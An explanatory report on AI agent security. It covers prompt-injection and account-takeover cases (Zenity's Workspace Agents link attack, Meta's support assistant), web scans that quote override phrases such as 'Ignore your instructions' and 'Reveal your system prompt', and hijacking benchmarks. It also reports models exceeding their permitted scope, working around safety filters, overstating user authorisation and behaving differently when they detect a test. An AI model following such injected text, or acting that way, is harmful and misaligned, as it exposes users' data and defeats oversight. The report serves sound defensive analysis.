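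In July 2026 Zenity disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which let employees build agents by describing what they want. Zenity Labs found that a link to the genuine ChatGPT site could carry instructions to the agent builder, which followed them as soon as the page opened. If a logged-in employee clicked the link, the builder created an agent for the attacker. The agent used services the employee had already connected, such as Outlook or Slack, so the employee saw no new permission request.

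The new agent checked the employee's inbox every five minutes for orders from the attacker and emailed back the results. By default it should have asked for approval before sending anything, but the link contained an instruction for the builder to turn approval off for Outlook. The builder's preview mode offered no protection either, because it ran the agent on the employee's real accounts.

Zenity's press release *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) says that any organisation using Workspace Agents was exposed. According to the technical account, however, the attack worked only if an employee with access to the feature had connected at least one service, was logged in and clicked the link. These conditions are common in an office, but each reduces the number of people an attacker could reach.

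OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, and that nobody had detected any abuse. Removing it is a more complete repair than filtering for suspicious wording, because an attacker cannot use a removed function by rewording the link.

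But another cause, according to Zenity, was that the builder could change security settings on instruction, including whether an agent needed approval. Zenity does not report that this has changed. If the builder still can, an attacker who found another way to give it instructions could turn approval off again.

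## Real attacks, web scans and surveys

In spring 2026, hackers found a flaw in an AI assistant that Meta had built to help people recover their accounts, and they exploited it for about six weeks. The case is unusual because researchers usually report a flaw before anyone is known to have been harmed by it, and because it has thousands of known victims. Other evidence about attacks outside the laboratory comes from scans of the web for hidden instructions and from surveys of companies.

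### Meta's support assistant

Meta announced the assistant in March 2026 to deal with problems such as forgotten passwords. Meta's human support for Instagram users had a poor reputation, and recovering a valuable account took weeks, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

The attack needed no technical skill beyond hiding one's location. Krebs on Security describes it from a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram:

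1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a computer is, to appear to be near the account owner's home town.
2. The attacker requested a password reset for the owner's Instagram account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code allowed the attacker to set a new password.

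*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (Willison, 2026) quotes the attacker's request, which began "Just link my new email address" and gave the target's username. The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at the new address, not that they owned the account.

Over the last weekend in May, hackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken several short usernames that could be resold to collectors for more than half a million dollars.

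Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. According to the entry, the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, so it affected an average of about 460 people a day. Instructions for the attack also began to spread on Telegram on 31 May, so publicity may have alerted Meta before its own monitoring did.

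It is less clear what the attackers did with most of the accounts. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, the attackers could have seen contact details, dates of birth, direct messages and information from linked services, but Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, they had accessed.

The attack appears to have failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, according to the hackers themselves. This setting requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. According to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack. The protection worked regardless of what the assistant did, but only for users who had switched it on.

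### Whether the assistant was at fault

Meta blamed the breach on other software. It wrote in its letter, quoted in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security), that the tool "functioned as intended". A bug in a separate code path meant that the system did not check whether the address supplied in the chat matched the one on the account. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent had not caused the problem.

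This explanation is plausible. If the check had worked, ordinary software would have refused the reset, whatever the model had output. Meta also says it removed the faulty code path, cancelled outstanding reset links and disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the breach. But this account comes from Meta, which had an interest in defending its new product.

Willison thinks nobody should connect a support bot to account recovery in a way that lets someone take over an account in one conversation. He thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection, since the hackers simply asked. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as open to persuasion and trickery as human support staff. That is true in general, but the video shows very little persuasion. A model trained to resist manipulation might also have complied, because legitimate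 users who have lost access to an old email account make the same request.

Meta and Willison can both be right. Strangers got in because a check was missing, and one missing check was enough because of the assistant's power. In Meta's defence, websites routinely reset passwords without human help, but they normally send the link to an address already on file. The risky step here was accepting a new address and resetting the password in the same conversation.

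Meta could have sent a warning to the old address and waited several days before sending a reset link to the new one. That would have given many owners time to object. The delay would also have annoyed people locked out of their own accounts, whom the assistant was supposed to help.

Meta never meant to send the reset links to strangers, so they were unauthorised outputs whichever component failed. The assistant was a confused deputy, and its identity check was weak, like those Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found in other companies' support agents.

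### The theft of Drift's access tokens

An attacker can also reach a company's data through the supplier of its AI product. Many clients of the software company Salesloft had connected its AI chat agent, Drift, to their customer records in Salesforce. Such a connection relies on an access token, like the one PocketOS's coding agent found, so a supplier with hundreds of clients may hold hundreds of tokens that give access to other companies' records.

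In August 2025, someone stole access tokens from Drift and used them to export large volumes of data from clients' Salesforce systems, including user lists and support cases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence team, dates the data thefts from 8 August or earlier to at least 18 August. One of the published queries requested up to 10,000 cases at once.

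The thief then searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other services. Customers and staff sometimes paste these into support cases, so one theft could lead to break-ins elsewhere. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connector and used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts.

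The advisory gives no total for the companies affected. Google's team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, an upper estimate of the known cases rather than a count of confirmed thefts. The thief sent ordinary database queries with stolen credentials. Nobody tricked a model, and the attack did not require any output from the chat agent. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts in its headline to a "third-party AI agent", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that an AI had leaked the data.

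The theft therefore doesn't count as an unauthorised AI output, but it shows how adopting an AI product can enlarge the attack surface. The furniture retailer, for example, might buy a chat agent and give the agent's supplier a token that can read every order. Testing the agent's replies thoroughly, filtering them and having staff approve each one wouldn't stop someone who stole the token from the supplier. A token that could only add new enquiries would be much less useful to a thief, and a limit on bulk exports would slow the thief down.

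Few companies look closely at such suppliers. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 15% of businesses, and 48% of large businesses, had formally reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers.

### Scans for hidden instructions on the web

Two studies published in 2026 searched for indirect prompt injections, often hidden from human visitors, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

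For *AI threats in the wild*, Google searched several of the archive's monthly snapshots, each of two to three billion pages. It first used software to find well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI", then used its Gemini model to separate real instructions from other text, such as articles about prompt injection. People reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless discussions of prompt injection.

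Most of the real instructions had aims other than theft, such as changing an AI's tone as a prank, getting it to recommend a business or keeping AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never stops loading. Google found a small number that sought private data and several that tried to delete files on the user's computer, but they were crude. It concluded that attackers had not yet adopted the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

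Google also reported that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the starting number, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) do give counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly websites), for 3,963 phrases. They then checked the 27,860 matches by grouping similar ones and inspecting the uncertain ones by hand. More than half were false alarms. The other 12,075 were instructions, found on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

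To learn more about the content of such instructions, Khodayari and colleagues added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and servers. This brought the collection to 15,387. They sorted the instructions by apparent aim, and some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical wording, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
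| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this text |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | If you are an AI, include this word |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore your instructions and do this |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Obtain private information | 13 | 10 | Reveal your system prompt |

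In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote about 81% of these instructions and visitors wrote under 2%, for example in comments. Many operators seem to be trying to stop AI companies from collecting their text, so calling every instruction an attack would be misleading. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues also checked earlier copies of the pages and found that about two-thirds of those archived a year before already contained such instructions.

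The 13 attempts to obtain private information are few but important to a company, because they mainly targeted customer-support agents and agents that carry out tasks. Nine were for the system prompt and four were for secrets. Another 157 instructions were meant to make an AI run damaging commands, such as deleting a table of users from a database.

### Whether the hidden instructions worked

Neither study observed a successful attack on a real organisation. A scan finds text on a page, but the archive does not show which AI agents read that page or what they did next.

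Khodayari and colleagues tested this separately by giving 13 models pages from the collection to summarise. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Commercial models such as GPT followed it in five of 800 runs. Small models given the page as plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, probably because removing the page's code also removed the signs that the instruction was hidden. Some of the apparent resistance occurred because long pages overloaded models before they could answer. The models also had no tools, so an instruction could at most spoil the summary.

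Google's study describes instructions that people had left on websites, and Google considered the destructive example it published unlikely to work. Commentators have sometimes treated the scans as evidence of successful attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026), by the chief strategy officer of Kiteworks, which sells data-protection software, cites Google and the security company Forcepoint as reporting that attackers were now using the technique against AI systems in use, resulting in stolen data and credentials. Google's study does not support that claim.

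The scans may also have missed some attacks. Both depend on known phrases, so they could miss an instruction in unusual words, in another language or inside an image. A website can show its hidden text only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media.

The biggest gap for a company with a support agent is email. No web scan covers the shared inbox and order notes that the furniture retailer's agent reads. Someone who wants the retailer's customer records can write to that inbox directly, as researchers did with Copilot and the copy of McKinsey's agent, and has little reason to put instructions on a public page and wait. The scans are more relevant if the agent also opens suppliers' websites. Hidden instructions were rarer on the most popular sites, but shopping and job-listing sites had higher rates, even among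 the better-known ones.

### Surveys of firms

In 2026, at least four surveys asked companies whether their AI agents had misbehaved. Businesses that sell software for building, managing or securing agents paid for all of these surveys.

Zenity commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). The security company Cequence paid for a study by the research firm EMA, which Mascellino (2026) covers in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and managing AI, hired the Harris Poll to survey chief information officers (CIOs), and The News International reports the results in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). The business software company ServiceNow polled cybersecurity leaders, and Kelly (2026) reports the results in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security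 incident”*.

| Sponsor | Respondents | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | Organisations | Agents exceeding their permissions | 53% occasionally or sometimes, 8% never |
| Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| Dataiku | 685 CIOs in eight countries | An agent breaking company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers | 31% overall, 53% in the UK |
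| ServiceNow | Cybersecurity leaders | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% in the UK |

The results range from 31% to 88% partly because the questions differ. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent does four things in one year. It tries to delete an order, but the software blocks the deletion. It sends a supplier an unplanned thank-you note. It refunds £180 to a buyer who lied about a cracked leg. It emails a customer's address to a stranger.

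All four surveys would presumably count the leaked address. The thank-you note was outside the agent's scope, so it belongs in Cequence's figure, but it hardly affected anyone and probably doesn't belong in Dataiku's. The false refund cost the company money even though the agent followed its policy. Security managers might disagree about whether the blocked deletion was an incident or proof that the controls work.

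More than half of Cequence's 65% were near misses. TechInformed breaks the figure down into 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on their organisation and 36% who had caught the problem before it did material harm. The sample came from organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already using or evaluating agents, so the result doesn't describe companies in general.

Dataiku's question is more relevant to outputs that reach outsiders, but it combines harm to the business with harm to customers. An agent that ran up a large computing bill would count the same as one that sent out private data. Press reports widened the meaning further. The headline of Cawley (2026), *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, describes a breach of policy as an agent going "rogue" and the CIOs who answered as "UK firms".

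The UK figure may also come from a small sample. IT Brief New Zealand reports that an earlier round of Dataiku's polling, in the winter of 2025–26, included 75 UK CIOs out of 600. If the later round had a similar number, the margin of error on the 53% would be about 11 percentage points in either direction. The gap between the UK and the 31% average is larger than that, so it is probably not just chance. AI agents in the UK may break policies more often, or British CIOs may notice more breaches, admit more of them or define a breach more broadly.

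Many respondents could not easily check the answers they gave. Only 49% of the UK CIOs in Dataiku's survey could provide an audit trail of an agent's actions. In Cequence's survey, just over 46% could not easily produce a full record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. Respondents were also more confident than their practices justified. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, only 32.7% set agents up with least privilege.

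In Cequence's survey, seven of the 202 organisations (3.5%) most often first learned from a customer or partner that an agent had overstepped. This low figure offers limited reassurance because it leaves out mistakes that the recipient never mentioned.

ServiceNow's 88% figure is the hardest to interpret, because "agent-related security incident" could mean an attack on an agent, a mistake by an agent or an agent account with excessive permissions. Kelly also reports that ServiceNow's security chief, Ben de Bont, presented the year's headline incidents as a warning to companies. Those incidents were mainly break-ins by AI developers' own models during tests, which are very different from the work of a support agent at an ordinary business.

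### What official statistics add

The UK government's survey is a useful check on these numbers because its sample of 2,112 businesses represents the whole country and its sponsors sell nothing. Ipsos, a research company, ran the survey between August and December 2025 and found that 21% of businesses, and 45% of large ones, had adopted some AI tools. ServiceNow's 88% could not describe UK firms as a whole, even if every business with AI tools had had an incident. Adoption has no doubt grown since, but it is unlikely to have quadrupled in a year. The 88% must describe a narrower group, presumably larger companies that already use agents.

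A broad definition can inflate official figures too. DSIT and the Home Office report that 43% of businesses had identified a cyber breach or attack in the previous 12 months, but about half of those had experienced only phishing. The median cost of the most disruptive breach or attack was £0, so a reader who saw only the 43% would probably imagine something much worse.

The survey's section on AI, new this year, shows that precautions lag behind adoption. Of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for its risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans to. The section covers adoption and precautions, not how often a company's own AI causes incidents, so that rate is still missing.

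### Victims, attempts and impressions

Breach filings give the number of victims, which companies have legal reasons to report accurately. But they cover only harms that the law requires companies to report. Maine's register covers account takeovers, for example, but not a chatbot wrongly promising a customer a refund. AI cases are also hard to find in the register, where Meta's entry gives the type of breach only as "Other". Like most case reports, the entry doesn't provide enough information to calculate an error rate.

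Web scans count attempted attacks, including those no agent read. Estimating the number of victims from these scans would require knowing how many agents opened the affected pages, what tools they had and how often they obeyed. The runs by Khodayari and colleagues cover only how often agents obeyed, and only for summaries.

Surveys record what managers noticed, remembered and chose to call an incident. They are the weakest measure of the three, but they can reveal mistakes that no law requires a company to disclose and no scan can detect, such as a discount that nobody approved. They would be more useful with questions about specific events, such as how many times in the past year an agent sent personal data to the wrong person outside the company.

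The three sources count different things, so a low number in one is not evidence against a high number in another. A search of more than a billion pages found thirteen attempts to extract private information, while attackers hijacked 20,225 Instagram accounts. Both figures can be right, because the people who took those accounts typed their request straight into Meta's chat window and did not need to hide anything on a website.

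## Experiments that measure how often models are hijacked or overstep

In a laboratory test, researchers decide how many attacks an agent faces and can count how many succeed, so they can calculate a success rate, which case reports, web scans and surveys don't provide. Published rates for current models range from below 0.1% to above 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests, so a rate means little without the test conditions.

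### How a test is built

A hijacking test needs a harmless task for the agent, one place where the attacker can put text, an action the agent must not take, and a way to check whether the agent took it. For the furniture retailer, the task might be to answer a customer's question about a late sofa. The attacker would control the delivery note on her order. The forbidden action would be refunding another customer's order, and a short program would search the payment records afterwards for such a refund.

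*AgentDojo* (2024) is an early and still widely used benchmark of this kind. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel booking service and a Slack workspace, with 97 realistic tasks. Pairing tasks with attackers' goals gave 629 test cases, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs. The attacker's text appears where outside text would, such as in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks what happened, for example whether the agent sent a message or moved money.

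AgentDojo also gives agents the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether they can carry it out. Without this check, a model could look secure simply because it can't complete a task such as a bank transfer.

Code can reliably check what an agent does, but it can't reliably check what the agent tells a customer. If the retailer's agent promised a 90-day return period that doesn't exist, the order and payment records would still be correct. A second language model can assess the reply, but it sometimes gets the assessment wrong.

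The attacks in *AgentDojo* were also relatively simple, as the paper states in its conclusion. Any fixed list of attacks goes out of date, because developers train new models to resist the known attacks while attackers look for others.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gets round this problem by inviting the public to attack AI models. Its three-week competition offered $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

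Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation co-authored the paper. The agent used tools for work such as online retail, finance or healthcare in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in eight. The final results exclude four scenarios that Gray Swan used only in an opening round.

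Anthropic helped design and sponsor a contest in which its own models did best. That is less worrying because participants saw the models under random names, so they didn't know which one they were attacking.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the forbidden action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Code usually checked the action. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to be above 7. Gray Swan added the concealment requirement because people tend to read an agent's final answer and not the long log of what it did.

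The concealment condition makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the condition. For the most resistant models the figure was between 1% and 3%. The higher rates, which count harmful actions whether or not they were concealed, are more relevant to a company whose agent works unsupervised. If the retailer's agent sends a stranger someone's address and says so in its reply, only the stranger reads that reply.

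Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack, the tools the agent had used and the exact action they had to cause. An attacker writing to the retailer's inbox would have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

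That fairly describes what the participants knew, but not their skill. The rate includes every failed attempt, including those by beginners, and a few people contributed a large share of the successes, so a practised attacker could do better than the average. Participants also had only one turn, so they could not build a deception over several messages, as someone writing to a support desk could.

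Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools, a group that includes support agents, at 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a screen and 2.51% for those working on code. More capable models were not reliably safer. Across all the models, scores on a test of scientific knowledge were only weakly related to resistance to attack, and that relationship could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on the test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability.

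Gray Swan then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely succeeded on the strongest. One group of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker could therefore develop a message against one company's agent and send it to many other companies' agents with a fair chance of success, even if those companies had chosen different models.

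### Which of the newest figures can be compared

Gray Swan's tests have produced at least three published attack success rates for Opus 4.5. Participants in the competition succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. When Gray Swan replayed its selection of successful attacks, 2.5% worked. The rate was 4.7% in another of its benchmarks, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes as using very strong attacks. Because the attacks differed between tests, a competition rate for one model isn't comparable with a benchmark rate for another.

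Gray Swan has since held more competitions, and it updates the benchmark with attacks from them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's report on its tests of the new model, uses the version dated 1 September. That version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, all of which had worked on several models. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker finds at least one working attack in a given number of tries.

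| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another developer. Most of the others fell between 24% and 53% after 15 tries. These numbers are comparable because Gray Swan ran the same attacks on every model. Anthropic also left out models that participants had targeted in the recent competitions, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse.

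The comparison is imperfect because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, but tested other developers' models as the public gets them, with whatever protections those include. Any resulting bias would be against Anthropic, so the gap is probably real.

Figures from different developers' reports are much harder to compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on prompt injection benchmarks but, unlike Anthropic's, did not break them down by type of agent, so a buyer could not tell from the two documents which model was safer for reading email.

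Two models can rank differently on different tests, even within one developer's report. Anthropic also measured Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 against stronger attackers, again without its special protections.

| Test | Share of attempts that succeeded, Fable 5.1 | Share of attempts that succeeded, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a screen, attacker optimised on the test cases | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| Browsing the web, attacks developed on an older Claude model | 2.64% | 2.09% |
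| Coding, attacking program trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Coding, a stronger version of that program | 56.87% | 90.93% |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 in one coding test and considerably less resistant in the other. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for a single try on the public benchmark and almost 57% for the strongest attacker. Anthropic describes the strongest attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because it had trained on the scenarios in the test. Real attackers can't usually practise on a copy of their target, though Zenity did something close to this with McKinsey's agent.

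The coding results also depend on a second model, because Anthropic's software passes requests that look like hacking to the older Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the last test of Fable 5.1, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. Customers would also have received the older model's answers, so the 57% is accurate for the product but not for Fable 5.1 itself. Few emails about tables would trigger this switch. In the benchmark's tool-using scenarios, it affected under 10% of requests, and no attack succeeded even after 15 tries.

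Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. The researchers criticised Anthropic for disclosing this under a reassuring headline, and they found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Both weaknesses matter to a support desk because some customers are dishonest.

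### What repetition does to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in 100 attempts and about 99% in 1,000.

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the next, which is rarely true. If some situations are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, repeated attempts on one target are less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against half of a company's agents and never against the other half. The average rate is 0.5%, but 100 attempts on an agent chosen at random have about a 32% chance of at least one success, rather than the 39% the formula gives.

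In these measurements, repeated attempts made attacks more likely to succeed, but by less than if each attempt were independent. The Decoder reports that the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, whereas independent attempts would have reached about 38% and 99%. When Opus 4.6 was operating a screen, according to VentureBeat, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, whereas independent attempts would have reached 86% after only ten. In the first coding test of Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 200 independent attempts per scenario should have produced at least one success in practically all 40 scenarios, but 13 had none.

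An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Participants in the Gray Swan competition saw how the agent had responded before they tried again. Successes against several models rose faster for a while, possibly because people were reusing an approach that had worked, but over the whole contest successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts.

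Attack attempts are least independent of each other after the first success. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who fails 150 times and then succeeds doesn't go back to a success rate of 0.5%, because the same message will probably work again.

A company that receives a thousand messages from an attacker might notice the flood and block the sender, but if the attacker spreads them across a thousand companies, each would see just one odd email. But many of these companies use the same few models, so the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and the attacker may get nothing from most campaigns and a great deal from one.

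### Tests without an attacker

Researchers can also measure how often an agent breaks the rules when there is no attacker. The best-known example for customer service is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has a written company policy and tools for changing orders or bookings. Code then compares the final state of the database with the state that correct handling of the request would have produced.

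GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Yao and colleagues also measured pass^k, the chance that an agent handles the same task correctly in all of k runs. For eight runs, GPT-4o scored below 25% on the shop's tasks. Companies have since replaced GPT-4o with better models, but the measure is still useful because an attacker needs only one success, so the agent has to be right every time. If runs are independent, an agent with a 90% chance of handling a request correctly has only about a 43% chance of doing so eight times in a row.

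An agent fails such a test if it pays a refund that the policy forbids, but also if it refuses one that the policy allows. The refusal sends nothing improper out of the company, so a low score does not necessarily mean a high rate of unauthorised output. A retailer would have to separate these mistakes before it could use the score, since forbidden refunds cost it money and wrongful refusals damage goodwill.

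*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang et al., Salesforce, 2025) included requests for confidential information, such as another customer's details. Without explicit instructions about confidentiality, the models tested almost never refused these requests. Adding such instructions made them refuse more often but also made them worse at their ordinary work. Those models are out of date too, but the trade-off may persist in some form, because an agent that refuses more readily will turn away more honest customers.

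Whether an action is permitted can depend entirely on the company's policy. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in testing agents against an attacker. The researchers planted instructions in skills, which are packages of guidance, often written by outsiders, that users add to an agent for a particular kind of work. Some instructions were plainly harmful. Others were ambiguous, such as an order to copy each finished document to an outside server. They tested the ambiguous ones under a policy that approved the action and under one that prohibited it, so the same behaviour was correct in one run and a security failure in the other.

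People install a skill so that an agent will follow its instructions, which gives the agent good reason to trust it. The attack success rate reached 80% for some leading models. For most models, more than half of the plainly harmful instructions worked at least once in five varied runs. The retailer would face this risk if it installed someone else's guide to handling returns.

AI developers run broader tests of whether a model stays within its limits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states, based on thousands of simulated scenarios, that this model is much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its boundaries.

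The rate was much higher in a much harsher test, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. Nobody had planted instructions to hijack the model. The result shows that a capable model can overstep often when its task is to break into a system, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the model would overstep while answering customers' questions.

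Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found a far lower rate. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around a safety filter or a faulty permission check, or started other agents with such checks turned off. It sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. The two percentages have different units, however. A completion is one model output, and a long task may need a hundred. At 0.01% per completion, about 1% of such tasks would contain at least one violation if violations were spread evenly. The figure also excludes any violations the monitoring missed.

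Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's investigators found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures that, a low rate of overstepping in simulations is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use than it appears.

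### Applying the rates to one company's agent

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, so a company cannot use it to forecast successful attacks without knowing how often it will be attacked, which it cannot learn from laboratory experiments. Suppose the retailer receives 5,000 emails a month, ten of them contain an attack, and 0.5% of attacks succeed. It should expect one successful attack every 20 months. If somebody uses a script to send 1,000 attacks over a weekend, it should expect about five to succeed.

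The rates are more useful for choosing between models if the same people ran the same attacks on each model and the test agents did work similar to what the organisation has in mind. A retailer would learn more from the tool-using scenarios than from an overall average that includes coding. In the Gray Swan competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it used tools.

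In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) planted instructions in the results of different tool calls. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, succeeded in 12 of 20 scenarios when the planted instructions were in the first result and in none when they were in the fourth or fifth. The zero does not show that the model had become more careful, because in most of the later cases it had finished its task before it reached the instructions. Some attacks would have succeeded if the same instructions had been in an email the agent always opens first.

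Twenty trials are also too few to establish safety. If none of 20 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 16%, according to Rashidi's confidence interval. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit when no attack succeeds is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so the rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 trials. To show that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds, the retailer would need about 30,000 trials without a successful attack, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack it had tried.

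A smaller test of the retailer's own agent is still worth running, because no public benchmark includes its refund tool, delivery notes or returns policy. The retailer could set up a copy of the system with invented customers, let testers write to the inbox, and use code to check for refunds on the wrong order or addresses sent to the wrong person. Rashidi's 460 trials cost under $0.36 in model fees, so the main expense would be the testers' time. The retailer would need to repeat the test whenever it gave the agent a new tool or the supplier changed the model, since a newer model may be easier to hijack.

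## Limits built around the model

Even if a model resists attacks well in tests, a company has to plan for a malicious email getting past it. Rules written in ordinary code still hold when that happens. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests assessing an agent partly by the most serious result it can produce before an independent decision can stop it. The furniture retailer's agent could refund up to £200 on every order in the system and email any customer's name and address to a stranger.

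### Access in the requester's name

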